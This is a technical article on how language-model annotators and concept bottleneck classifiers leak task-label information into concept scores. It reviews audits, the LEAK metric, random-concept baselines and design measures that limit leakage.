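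Authorship is not a task label, and originality is vaguer than most concepts in a concept bottleneck. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) describes an experiment that is closer to task-label leakage in one respect, because the false statement was about the answer itself. GPT-4.1 classified 219 samples from a system that checks messaging campaigns as compliant, drifting or prohibited. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 68% when the prompt included a wrong label as the result of an earlier evaluation. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 samples correctly without the earlier result, and it switched to the wrong label in the prompt for 17 of them (about 10%). The experiment shows that a false label can change a model's verdict, but not that it would also change the model's answers about separate concepts.

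The experiment also included an instruction to disregard earlier results. With it, the wrong labels caused no measurable loss of accuracy, although 7 of 163 correct answers still switched. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5. A low earlier score reduced its score by 0.43 points without the instruction and 0.46 with it. Telling an annotator to ignore the overall verdict may therefore work for one concept and fail for another, so it needs testing each time.

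Kapetanovic and colleagues also found a reason to compare two stated labels rather than a stated label with none. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 when the prompt described the text as a revision, and 4.36 when it also listed an attempt number and an earlier score. Whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. The presence of the extra information may have been enough to lower the rating, but someone who compared only the first and last prompts might attribute the drop to a low earlier score. The researchers say that separating these causes would take a matched prompt with an irrelevant number.

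### Label ablation in published work

No published experiment appears to compare a language model's concept annotations from prompts with and without the task label while holding the trusted concept values fixed. Some systems hide the label at some stage, but without measuring the effect.

Feng and colleagues offer the option of hiding the outcome from the language model when it proposes concepts. The prompt can ask for a concept that predicts "some label Y" instead of one that predicts hospital readmission. They suggest this for cases where the model's prior knowledge of the outcome might be misleading. It could also lead to fewer concepts that restate the label, since a model can't easily paraphrase an outcome that the prompt doesn't name. Hiding the outcome at this stage doesn't directly affect the scores, because annotation happens later with a different prompt.

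Butler and colleagues gave the task, the possible labels and labelled examples to the model that proposes definitions, but left all of these out of the annotation prompt. They did not test an annotation prompt that included the task, so their results can't show whether leaving it out reduced leakage.

The closest published ablation, in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026), tests image classifiers based on CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image. In a common design, a language model describes each class, and CLIP scores the image against texts that combine the class name with a description, such as "strawberry, which is red". The classifier picks the class with the highest average score. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, accuracy was 59.5% with names and descriptions, 55.3% with names alone, and 15.5% with descriptions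 alone.

The scores that appeared to measure redness or seeds mostly measured resemblance to a strawberry. A black-and-white sketch of a strawberry could match "strawberry, which is red" well because of the word "strawberry". CLIP might also struggle to score a description without the class name. To test this, Gare and colleagues used training images to choose five descriptions per class from the same pool, and accuracy rose to 19.4%. With a larger pool and no limit on the number of descriptions, it reached 45.5%. CLIP can therefore extract a good deal from descriptions without names, so its difficulty with them doesn't fully explain the original collapse in accuracy.

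The 44-point fall does not measure label leakage as the term is used for concept scores. The prompts named every candidate class, not just the correct one, and Gare and colleagues measured the whole classifier's accuracy without checking whether each description was true of the image. A matching test for language models would need trusted answers about each concept, like those in *CEBaB*, and a control prompt that explains the concepts equally well without mentioning the label.

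## Comparing the classifier with what true concepts can support

Researchers can test for leakage without changing the annotator's prompt by checking whether the finished classifier is more accurate than its concepts allow. Suppose someone who knew the true quality of the food, the service and the noise level could predict 70% of reviewers' verdicts. If a classifier that uses scores for those three concepts predicts 85%, the scores probably contain other information.

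The 70% is the concept-only baseline. To measure it, researchers train the same kind of label predictor on the same texts, but give it trusted concept labels in place of the annotator's scores:

excess accuracy = accuracy with the annotator's scores − accuracy with trusted labels

The comparison requires training each predictor on the same kind of input it is tested on. Testing a predictor on true concept values after training it on leaky scores measures how badly a user's corrections would disrupt it, not what true concepts can support.

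The comparison covers all the concepts at once, so it can detect many small leaks that would each look harmless. But it needs trusted labels for every concept, and few datasets have them. The standard image dataset that does is a collection of bird photographs.

### An audit of the bird benchmark

CUB-200-2011, or CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one paid online worker marked which of 312 attributes, such as a curved beak, it showed and how certain they were. Koh and colleagues later reduced the attributes to 112 concepts and took a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same concept labels. Concept bottleneck models trained on these labels usually identify about 70% of the birds. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists 69.9% and 70.4% for two standard designs.

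In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this accuracy the concepts can explain. They trained three kinds of predictor on the workers' annotations of individual photographs. The best, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the test birds, whereas random guessing would identify 0.5%.

The published models learned from the species-level labels, so setting their 70% against 37.5% mixes two kinds of label. The audit also allows a closer comparison, because Saralajew and colleagues trained a standard concept bottleneck on the workers' annotations too. They then froze its concept scores and fitted a new linear predictor to them:

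| Source of the 112 concept values | Birds identified |
|---|---|
| Workers' annotations of each photograph | 37.5% |
| Network trained on those annotations, scores rounded to yes or no | 52.1% |
| The same network, soft scores | 57.2% |
| Network trained on species-level labels, soft scores | 69.0% |

Even after rounding, the network's concept scores contained more information about the species than the annotations it was trained on. The network was also trained on species labels, so training favored scores that carried species information.

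The accuracy to compare with the baseline is the one a predictor reaches using only the displayed scores. In a concept embedding model, the label predictor receives a hidden vector for each concept as well as the score that users see. Trained on the workers' annotations, such a model identified 67.5% of the birds, but a predictor given only its displayed scores identified 52.2%. The other 15 points came from the hidden vectors. A linear predictor that receives only a language model's answers has no hidden vectors to use, so any accuracy above the baseline must come from the answers.

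### Labels that already contain the species

The species-level labels can't provide a concept-only baseline. Each species has its own combination of the 112 concepts, so a predictor could identify the species from the true labels every time. Conversely, a network that recognises the species can give all 112 "correct" concept labels without examining the beak or the wings.

The species-level labels and the workers' annotations agree on only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Agreement rises to just 84% for the annotations that workers were most certain of, so careless guesses don't explain most of the mismatch. Some concepts are hidden in the photograph, like the legs of a bird in thick foliage. Others vary within a species, for instance between males and females, and the majority vote keeps only the more common form. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the worker saw a concept that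 the species-level label marks as absent.

The standard concept bottleneck nevertheless matched 94.8% of the species-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues argue that accuracy far above 82% is possible only if a network infers concepts from the species. The exact limit is uncertain, because some of the disagreement comes from mistakes that a more careful observer would avoid. But no observer can see a hidden leg, so very high concept accuracy on these labels suggests leakage.

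This also casts doubt on the common safeguard of fully training the concept network before the label predictor, so that the species label never directly shapes the concept scores. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a version trained this way and calls the method a "zero-leakage protocol". With only 16 concepts, the classifier still identified 72.1% of the birds. In the audit, scores from a network trained only on species-level concept labels also supported 72.1% accuracy, with all 112 concepts. With separate training, the network still learns to recognise species from concept labels that are identical across a species.

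### Restricting what each score can see

Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph could affect each concept score to find out how species information enters the scores. A standard network can use the whole bird, and even the background, to decide whether the beak is curved. Their local networks compute each score from a single patch of at most 33 by 33 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, about 2% of the area.

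| What each score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Birds identified from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 95.8% | 72% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

The fall from 72% to 43% suggests that much of the species information came from outside the relevant part of the bird. It isn't an exact measure, because small patches also make shapes and patterns harder to recognise, and the local networks may differ from the standard one in other ways. When the researchers trained the 33-pixel network on the species as well, the share of birds identified from its scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

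At 43%, the local classifier is close to the concept-only baseline, but some of its scores still depend on the wrong evidence. Saralajew and colleagues checked which patch had produced each score. The patch was near the right place 80% of the time for concepts about the head, but only 18% of the time for concepts about the body. The network often scored the belly or the wings from a patch on the head, which is a good guide to the species. Training on the workers' annotations made this less common, and the patch was then near the right place 59% of the time for the head and 46% for the body.

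### Why 37.5% is a reference and not a ceiling

Each photograph had only one annotator, and mistakes in the trusted labels lower the baseline. Suppose, for example, that the true values of eleven concepts each match a yes/no task label for 65% of inputs, independently of one another given the label. A majority vote over the true values predicts the task label 85% of the time. If people mislabel each concept for a random 15% of inputs, their concept labels match the task label only 60.5% of the time, and the vote's accuracy drops to 76%. A language model that scored every concept correctly would then beat the human baseline by nine points without any leakage.

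Yes/no labels also discard detail, such as whether a yellow breast is pale or bright, which a soft score can keep. For these reasons, Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as the middle of a "reference band" rather than a strict limit. When they masked every annotation the worker was not fully certain of, the best accuracy fell to 25.3%, because the remaining labels, though more reliable, were far fewer.

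A baseline can also be too high if the outcome or an overall impression influenced the people who labelled the concepts. The excess then looks smaller than it is. The species-level labels are an extreme case, with a baseline of 100%.

For text, the *CEBaB* restaurant reviews would provide a better baseline, because five people labelled each review for four aspects and a majority vote removes many individual mistakes. Researchers could fit one regression to the human labels and another to a language model's scores for the same aspects, with the same possible answers. If the regression on the model's scores were more accurate, the difference would be harder to attribute to noise or finer detail. It could still come from a halo effect that the language model has and the crowdworkers lack, which the test is meant to detect.

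### The LEAK score

A comparison that uses all the concepts can miss leakage when the true concepts predict the label well. If food quality alone nearly determines the rating, the baseline is already high, and a service score that secretly copies the rating adds little. Debole and colleagues avoid this by starting with the concepts that should be least useful. Their LEAK score takes five steps:

1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first.
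2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the true value of the first concept, and another from the predicted score for that concept.
3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 from the second's. F1 combines two rates, the share of positive predictions that are right and the share of real positives that the classifier finds, and its maximum is 1.
4. Repeat with the first two concepts, the first three, and so on up to all k.
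5. Average the gaps, counting negative ones as zero, and divide by the largest value the average could have had.

As a formula:

LEAK = (1 / kZ) × Σ max(gapₗ, 0), where Z = 1 − the average F1 of the true concepts

Here is a constructed example with three concepts:

| Concepts used | F1 with true values | F1 with predicted scores | Gap counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Noise and service | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
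| Noise, service and food | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0 |

The average gap is 0.133. The average F1 with true values is 0.633, so Z is 0.367, and LEAK is 0.133 / 0.367 = 0.36. With all three concepts, the predicted scores do slightly worse than the true values, so the ordinary comparison shows no excess. LEAK detects that the predicted noise scores are far better at predicting the label than the true noise values are.

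Debole and colleagues applied the score to five kinds of image classifier on three datasets. The tasks were to detect a red pill among computer-drawn objects (Shapes3d), label photographs of celebrities as male or female (CelebA), and identify birds (CUB). One kind of classifier learned its concepts from LLaVA-Phi3, a small vision-language model that gave yes/no answers about the training images. A network learned to reproduce these answers, and a linear predictor used the network's scores.

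| | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's answers: precision | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| LLaVA's answers: recall | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| F1 for the label | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| LEAK | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| LEAK for a network trained on human concept labels | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

Precision is the share of LLaVA's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the concepts present that LLaVA finds. Both are averages.

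The 0.99 on CelebA is close to the maximum. By the formula, the scores would have to predict the label almost perfectly at nearly every step, starting with the concept least related to being male or female. The average F1 over the steps would have to exceed 0.99, which is higher than the 0.95 the classifier reached with all 39 concepts, so the exact value deserves some caution. A high value for this classifier is still plausible, because the researchers' prompts told LLaVA each image's true class before asking whether the image contained the concept.

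LLaVA could therefore base its answers on the stated class, and training on those answers could teach the network to detect the class in new photographs. The result is a clear reason not to name the label in an annotation prompt. It doesn't show how much leakage LLaVA would produce if it had to infer the label, because the researchers did not run a version without the class name.

The network trained on human labels also leaked on CelebA, with a score of 0.41. Part of that may be legitimate detail that the yes/no human labels leave out, since LEAK compares those labels with continuous predicted scores.

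### Low leakage with useless concepts

On Shapes3d, LLaVA's answers were mostly wrong, and the classifier trained on them had a label F1 of 0.54, which Debole and colleagues describe as almost random. Its LEAK was 0.14, about the same as the 0.18 of the network trained on human labels, which detected both the concepts and the red pill almost perfectly. Another classifier, trained on concept labels from an object detector, had the lowest LEAK on Shapes3d, 0.06, and the worst F1, 0.52.

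These classifiers score well on LEAK because LEAK, like the information-theoretic measures, counts only surplus information about the label, and random answers contain none. Skirzyński and colleagues measured almost no leakage in the concept scores of a design called ECBM. They explain that ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its predictions hardly depend on those scores.

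The 0.02 on CUB has a different explanation. LLaVA's answers there were fairly accurate, and the classifier worked about as well as the one trained on human labels. But the usual 112 concept labels are identical for every photograph of a species. If Debole and colleagues used those labels, the true concepts identify the species increasingly well as the list grows, which leaves little room for the predicted scores to do better. The ordering is also doubtful. Step 1 needs a correlation between each concept and the label, but 200 species have no numerical order, so the concepts that come first may not be the least informative. A low score on CUB is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are clean.

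Anyone who reports LEAK should also report concept accuracy and label accuracy, because low leakage is good only if the classifier's concepts are accurate and its predictions depend on them.

### Irrelevant and random concepts

When nobody has labelled the concepts, researchers can replace them with concepts that should be useless for predicting the task label, so they know the concept-only baseline is chance. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes artificial datasets designed so that the concepts reveal nothing about the label. A classifier using soft concept scores was still highly accurate on these datasets, while the accuracy of one using hard scores fell to about 50%.

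In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) report that their linear concept bottlenecks classified real photographs of 100 kinds of object with more than 85% accuracy, even when the concepts were random strings of letters or words from Roman law.

The reason is algebra. Many image classifiers turn the image into a list of numbers, f(x), multiply it by one table of weights to get concept scores, and multiply those by a second table to get the prediction:

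prediction = W₂(W₁ f(x)) = W f(x)

Two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to one, so the concepts between them need not restrict the information that reaches the label predictor. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, a and b. One meaningless concept gives the score 2a + b, and another gives a − b. Adding the scores yields 3a, and subtracting twice the second from the first yields 3b. A linear label predictor can therefore recover the whole image from the scores of two meaningless concepts.

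A large set of concepts makes leakage easier. Debole and colleagues gave every classifier the same 112 concepts for CUB, though three of the classifiers had originally used 370, 723 and at least 2,000. These three were less accurate than in their original papers. Debole and colleagues suspect that a longer list carries more label information even if its concepts are meaningless. A set of irrelevant concepts used for comparison should therefore be the same size as the real set.

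Tapli and colleagues argue that comparing relevant with irrelevant concepts should become standard practice. If both sets give the same accuracy, that accuracy is not evidence that the named concepts matter. If the irrelevant set does much worse, the names make some difference, but the scores for the relevant concepts may still leak the task label. For example, a language model scoring restaurant reviews could answer "no" to every question about Roman law and still raise the service score of every review by a delighted customer.

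The algebra doesn't apply directly to a language model that answers yes or no, because its answers are not a linear function of the text. The problem can still arise with these hard answers. Sun, Yuan and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that adding meaningless hard concepts can raise a classifier's accuracy.

Plausible questions that the text doesn't answer test a language model better than random strings, since the model will probably say that none of the strings is present. For example, the model could rate each restaurant's wheelchair access using only reviews that people have confirmed don't mention it. If the answers to ten such questions predict the star rating well above chance, the model is inferring them from the rest of the review. The test should use the same answer options as the real concepts.

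### The annotator's own answer to the task

The language model's accuracy when it predicts the task label directly is a second easily obtained reference. If the model only copied its guess at the label into the concept scores, the scores could contain no more information about the label than the guess does. The model's direct accuracy therefore indicates how accurate a classifier could be from copying alone.

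Ludan and colleagues compared their Text Bottleneck Model with GPT-4's direct predictions on twelve datasets. GPT-4 saw up to ten labelled examples, while the bottleneck usually learned from 250. These are the accuracies on the nine classification tasks:

| Task | Text Bottleneck Model | GPT-4 directly |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.6% | 91.2% |
| Product reviews | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| Sentiment of lines of poetry | 80.0% | 62.8% |
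| Whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| News topics | 86.0% | 90.8% |
| Patent categories | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| Purpose of scientific citations | 72.4% | 68.8% |
| Fake news | 75.5% | 84.2% |
| Partisan news | 80.4% | 80.8% |

On five of the nine tasks, the two are within about one percentage point of each other. Most test sets had 250 texts, so each text accounts for 0.4 points. On the remaining three datasets, which require a number instead of a category, GPT-4's direct predictions had the smaller error on both sets of restaurant reviews and the larger error on hate speech.

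When the two scores match, as they do on film reviews, GPT-4 may have copied its verdict into the concepts, or the concepts may capture everything that matters about the verdict. A concept-only baseline could help distinguish these explanations. If true concepts supported only 75% on film reviews, the gap between 75% and 91.6% would need another source, and GPT-4's own guess would be an obvious candidate. If true concepts supported 91%, there would be almost no gap to explain.

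The shortfall on fake news doesn't rule out leakage either. An annotator can leak part of its information about the label into the concept scores, and when the concepts are weak, that part can account for most of the classifier's accuracy.

An excess over the direct answer is more informative, but it needs careful interpretation. On poetry, the bottleneck beat GPT-4 by 17 points, although reviewers had found faults of almost every kind in its concepts. One explanation is that the label predictor learned the dataset's boundaries between labels from the 250 labelled lines. If GPT-4 tends to call neutral lines positive, a regression can learn to correct for that, even when its inputs only repeat GPT-4's impression of the label. A fairer reference would correct the direct answers in the same way, by fitting a small predictor from GPT-4's verdicts to the true labels on the same 250 texts. Asking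 GPT-4 for a probability would capture more of its impression than a one-word verdict does.

### A task the annotator could not do

Butler and colleagues' credit-risk experiment is a stronger case. When Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted defaults directly, it was right 50.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of defaults and non-defaults. The logistic regression on its ten yes/no answers was right 69.0% of the time.

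Calibrating the verdicts better could not have closed that gap. In the direct test, Claude labelled 80% to 84% of the risky applicants "at risk", but also 74% to 86% of the safe ones. With rates in the middle of those ranges, the verdict provides less than a thousandth of a bit of information about the outcome. No predictor could reach 69% with so little information, so copied verdicts can't explain the result.

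The content of the features supports the same conclusion, since they are numerical thresholds and the annotation prompt leaves out the task. The feature search used the true outcomes to find which thresholds matter, so the classifier learned something about credit that was missing from Claude's direct answers. Claude might still have a graded sense of risk that doesn't show in a one-word answer, but it would have little reason to use it when comparing two numbers.

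The credit data would allow an exact concept-only baseline with little work. The reports began as a table of numbers, so a program could compute the ten true answers for every applicant, and the same regression could be trained on those answers. If it also reached about 69%, there would be no excess to attribute to leakage.

The results on Butler and colleagues' other two tasks are less clear. On news topics, direct classification reached 89.7% and the features 81.3%. Claude has much more information about the topic than its ten answers convey, and some of the 81.3% could be leakage. On emotions in online comments, the features reached 41.0% and direct classification 38.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between test splits.

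A model's direct answers to the task are most useful for checking leakage when they are poor, because the model then has no good guess to leak into its concept scores. When the model does the task well, as with the sentiment of reviews, its direct accuracy doesn't show whether the scores contain leaked labels.

### An older test for free-text explanations

Researchers met a similar problem earlier with language models that explain their answers in sentences. An explanation can help a reader predict the answer simply by stating it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, therefore trained a second model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and counted the explanation as leaking if the prediction was correct. They then measured how much adding each explanation to the question improved the second model's predictions, averaged the improvement within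 the leaking and non-leaking groups, and gave the two averages equal weight.

By this test, explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time for common-sense questions and about 97% for a task on whether one sentence follows from another. Hase and colleagues don't regard such leakage as a fault in itself, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. But their score is undefined when every explanation leaks. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, instead use a small model to find the words that give the answer away, and train the evaluating model to ignore them. When they took human explanations and added a sentence stating the answer, their score rose only from 0.115 to 0.119, while a simpler measure of usefulness rose from 0.138 to 0.406.

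Both ideas apply to the snippets that the Text Bottleneck Model quotes for each concept. A small model could try to predict the star rating from only the snippets quoted for service. Success alone would be weak evidence of leakage, because good service really does raise ratings. But if the small model relies on phrases like "five stars" and "never again" rather than words like "attentive" and "rude", then GPT-4 has quoted overall verdicts as evidence about service. This check would miss cases where GPT-4 quotes a harmless sentence about the waiter but bases its score on the rest of the review.

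## Designs that limit leakage

A developer can limit leakage when choosing the concepts, prompting the annotator, recording the scores and fitting the label predictor. Each measure blocks a different route for leakage. Much of the evidence comes from trained image networks, so it doesn't always apply to a language model that answers questions about a text.

### Filtering the concepts

A filter can remove concepts that restate the label. The simplest filter bans label names. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* uses GPT-4.1 to name visual concepts, instructs it not to use class names, and makes it try again if it does. A ban like this would stop "five-star restaurant" but not "overall restaurant quality". To catch paraphrases, a person or a second model must read each question and judge whether a correct answer would determine the label.

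The two most accurate runs of the Text Bottleneck Model on one set of restaurant reviews both contained concepts that restated the label, so a developer who filters out such concepts should expect the error to rise.

Concepts that can't be judged from the input are also worth removing. Concept lists that language models wrote for image classifiers have included "loud music" and, for skin lesions, "warm to the touch". Neither is visible in a photograph, so any score has to come from something else, possibly the label. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) runs an object detector over the training images and drops every concept the detector never finds. For text, a developer could drop concepts that most of the texts don't address.

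### How many concepts the classifier can use

Weak leakage in individual scores adds up across many scores. In the earlier example, where each score copies the label 30% of the time, a majority vote of three scores would recover the label 72% of the time, and a vote of eleven would recover it 85%.

Meaningless concepts can also pass a whole image on to a linear label predictor if there are enough of them, and Srivastava and colleagues calculate how many it takes. Suppose a network describes each image with d numbers, and each of the k concept scores is a random weighted sum of those numbers. A label predictor that imitates a linear classifier built directly on the d numbers then has an average squared error of at most:

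E(k) ≤ λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² if k is less than d, and 0 otherwise

w is the list of weights in the original classifier, and λ is the largest variance of the image descriptions in any direction. If each image description has 512 numbers, 128 meaningless concepts lower the limit on the error by a quarter, and 512 lower it to zero.

They therefore recommend limiting the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for each class. To reach a low NEC, they train the label predictor with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. At an NEC of 5, the classifier uses five concepts per class on average, few enough for a person to read them all.

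| Images and network | Random concepts, NEC of 5 | VLG-CBM, NEC of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), CLIP | 67.6% | 88.6% |
| 200 bird species (CUB), CLIP | 25.4% | 60.4% |
| 200 bird species (CUB), ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 75.8% |

The limit makes random concepts less useful, but a classifier using them with ResNet-18 still identifies more than two thirds of the birds, probably because that network's image features already separate the species well.

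Displaying only the five most important concepts cannot replace training with that limit. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per class from three earlier classifiers, between 49% and 98% of the predictions changed, so many had depended on concepts that a short explanation would have left out.

A low NEC can also be too strict. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in total, which may not cover all the ways members of a class differ. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* proposes counting the concepts needed to account for 95% of the contributions to a prediction. The classifier can then keep a long list of concepts as long as it uses only a few for each image.

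Neither count limits what a single score contains. Eight yes/no answers can give each of 200 species its own code, and a single score can leak a yes/no label by copying it.

### Keeping the label out of the annotation

A short list of concepts does little to limit leakage when the annotations contain the label, as VLG-CBM shows. Its object detector searches each training image only for the concepts listed for that image's true class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* replaced all of VLG-CBM's bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", and the classifier still came close to the accuracy of a network without concepts, using only one or two concepts per prediction. If the detector can mark a phrase as present only in pictures of one species, a model that learns to predict the phrase has nearly learned to predict the species.

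They then had the detector search every image for every concept. Accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts. With about five real concepts per prediction, the classifier identified 69.1% of the birds, compared with 76.7% for the network without concepts. This is good evidence for hiding the true class from the annotator, but they estimate that annotating ImageNet this way would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

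A language model can guess the label even if nobody states it, so hiding it is only a start. Four further measures address the guess:

| Measure | What it should prevent | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept per call | Answers that influence one another | One call for each concept | Roughly halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's essay scores; effects on accuracy elsewhere were mixed |
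| No task or label names in the prompt | Answers that fit the task instead of the text | Questions may become less clear | Butler and colleagues do this, but without a comparison |
| A "not mentioned" answer | Guesses from the overall verdict when the text is silent | Loses some correct inferences | Two of Wang and Song's three models reliably used "cannot determine" for occupation, age and country |
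| A required quotation | Scores with no basis in the text | Longer answers | Nearly all quotations in the study of temple reviews were genuine, but many did not support the score |

The first measure is therefore the best tested, though it was tested on essay quality rather than on concepts. Support for using the other measures against label leakage comes more from reasoning about how labels leak than from direct measurement.

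Putting only one input in each call may also help. In a test on bird photographs, GPT-4.1 looked for one concept at a time, either in a grid of 25 images or in each image separately. Its answers matched human labels 69.5% of the time with the grid and 74.0% with single images. Using single images would raise the cost of annotating ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. The test measured accuracy, not leakage, but it is relevant to systems such as the Text Bottleneck Model, which puts several texts into one prompt.

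The benefit of a "not mentioned" answer depends on what the other answers mean. An example prompt from Feng and colleagues asks whether a clinical note mentions the patient having stable blood pressure. This wording restricts the model to what the note says, but a 0 can mean either that the blood pressure was unstable or that the note doesn't discuss it. *MedicalBench* (2026), a test of how well models find medical concepts in hospital notes, uses three categories that avoid part of this problem. A concept is explicit if a passage supports it, implicit if it takes clinical inference (a low haemoglobin level implies anaemia), and unrelated if the note doesn't support it. A developer could use these categories and fit the label predictor with and without the implicit answers to see how much of its accuracy depends on inference.

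### Extracting the passages before scoring them

A model that has to quote a passage about the service still reads the rest of the review, and can base its score on that. A two-stage design would prevent this by withholding the other text, such as the praise for the food or the sentence that awards five stars, from the model that assigns the score. One model, the extractor, copies out every passage about the service. Another, the scorer, receives only those passages and the question, and answers "not mentioned" if there are none.

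The extractor can still leak the label through its choice of passages. Suppose every review in a set contains one compliment and one complaint about the service, so the true value is always "mixed". The extractor quotes only one of the two passages, and in 70% of reviews it picks the one that agrees with the reviewer's verdict. Even if every quotation is genuine and the scorer reads each one correctly, the scores carry 0.12 bits of information about the label when good and bad verdicts are equally common, while the true concept carries none.

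The extractor can also return passages that are only loosely relevant. If it returns "everything was perfect" as a passage about the service, the overall verdict still reaches the scorer.

One possible fix is to show the extractor a single sentence at a time and ask whether that sentence concerns the service. The extractor then can't use the review's verdict to choose between sentences, though a sentence may contain a verdict of its own. This method requires more calls and loses context, since "they never came back" could refer to the waiters or to the reviewer's friends. A person could check the extractor by marking every remark about the service in a sample of reviews. If the extractor misses more complaints in favourable reviews than in unfavourable ones, the verdict is leaking into its output.

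This design is a proposal, but parts of it exist in other systems. In *VeriDx* (2026), a language model diagnoses patients in stages. Between two stages, a model extracts only the results of the tests already ordered, so the rest of that part of the record stays hidden. The extracted results are used for diagnosis, not concept scoring, so we can't infer from *VeriDx* how much label leakage a separate extractor would remove.

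### Rounding the scores

Researchers first studied leakage in soft scores. In a well-known 2021 demonstration, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only two concepts, whether the digit was a 3 and whether it was a 4. They removed every 3 and 4 from the training and test images, so the true answer to both questions was always no. The classifier should have done no better than chance, but it was right about 69% of the time. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* describes and repeats this experiment, reporting an accuracy of 67.3% with soft scores and 50.5% with hard ones.

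The concept network had learned to give every digit a low score, but the scores differed between digits. In a hypothetical case, it might give many 7s a score of 0.02 and many 0s a score of 0.01. Both scores mean "no", but a label predictor can learn that 0.02 suggests an odd digit. Rounding both scores to 0 removes the difference.

The 2022 paper concluded that leakage comes solely from soft scores, but its tests also showed that rounding them to hard scores can lower accuracy. In one artificial dataset, the concept was uncertain for one class of points and clear for the other, so the uncertainty helped distinguish them. Soft scores gave 99.7% accuracy and hard scores 51.9%. As a compromise, the researchers ran the concept network many times with some of its neurons randomly switched off, rounded each answer and averaged the results. This method reached 95.2% accuracy on the artificial dataset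 and stayed at chance on the digits.

The conclusion that rounding removes leakage doesn't hold for a language model whose answers depend on its guess at the label. Rounding worked in the digit experiment because the correct answer was always "no". In the earlier example of the slow but friendly waiter, the reviewer's delight pushed the answer over the threshold, so rounding enlarges the effect.

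Makonnen and colleagues also note that leakage still occurs with scores of 0 and 1, although it is weaker. The "bird pizza" annotations only marked concepts as present or absent, yet a network still learned the species from them. Rounding addresses information hidden in the exact value of a score, so it should be combined with measures that protect the task label itself.

### Penalising leakage in training

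Developers who replace the language model with a smaller network can train that network to leak less. Almudévar and colleagues penalize any information in the network's internal representation of a concept that can't be predicted from the concept's true value. They tested this penalty on two sets of computer-drawn objects, where the task was to name an object's shape and the concepts provided little information about shape.

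| | First set (MPI3D) | Second set (Shapes3D) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside information, standard bottleneck | 28.1% | 18.1% |
| Outside information, strongest penalty | 0% | 0% |
| Task accuracy, standard bottleneck | 99.9% | 100% |
| Task accuracy, strongest penalty | 24.9% | 30.1% |

"Outside information" is the percentage by which the representation reduces uncertainty about certain task-related properties not listed as concepts, once the concepts are known. The fall in accuracy is large, but it is expected from scores without leakage when the concepts are uninformative. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the penalty had much less effect, reducing outside information from 18.5% to 17.6% and accuracy from 73.8% to 70.5%.

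Moreau and colleagues penalise label leakage more directly, using the difference between the label information in the score and in the reference concept:

penalty = ([I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y)] / H(Y))²

On news articles with pictures, the penalty reduced average leakage by 73%, from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%. For example, early in training, scores for the concept "athletic performance" differed between articles on food, music and technology, although the concept should matter little to any of them. Later, the scores for the three topics were nearly the same. In the full system, which also has a more flexible label predictor, correcting the concept scores consistently improved the predictions.

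This penalty depends on the reference labels. Because the difference is squared, the penalty applies whether the network has more task-label information than the reference or less. If the reference scores already encode the task label, as they do after Automatic Concept Correction, the penalty trains the network to encode it too. Trusted concept labels are often unavailable, and *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes limiting leakage as much more challenging in that case.

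### A channel for what the concepts miss

Designers can restrict which concepts the label predictor uses for each label. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports less leakage when researchers fix the permitted connections in advance. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges the decision as a tree, with separate concepts at each branch. With random concepts, this design reached only 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than an ordinary bottleneck with the same number of concepts. Both designs need a sensible structure, and neither makes the individual concept scores accurate.

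Another approach accepts that the concepts are incomplete and gives the missing information its own route:

prediction = w₁Ĉ₁ + … + wₖĈₖ + r(x)

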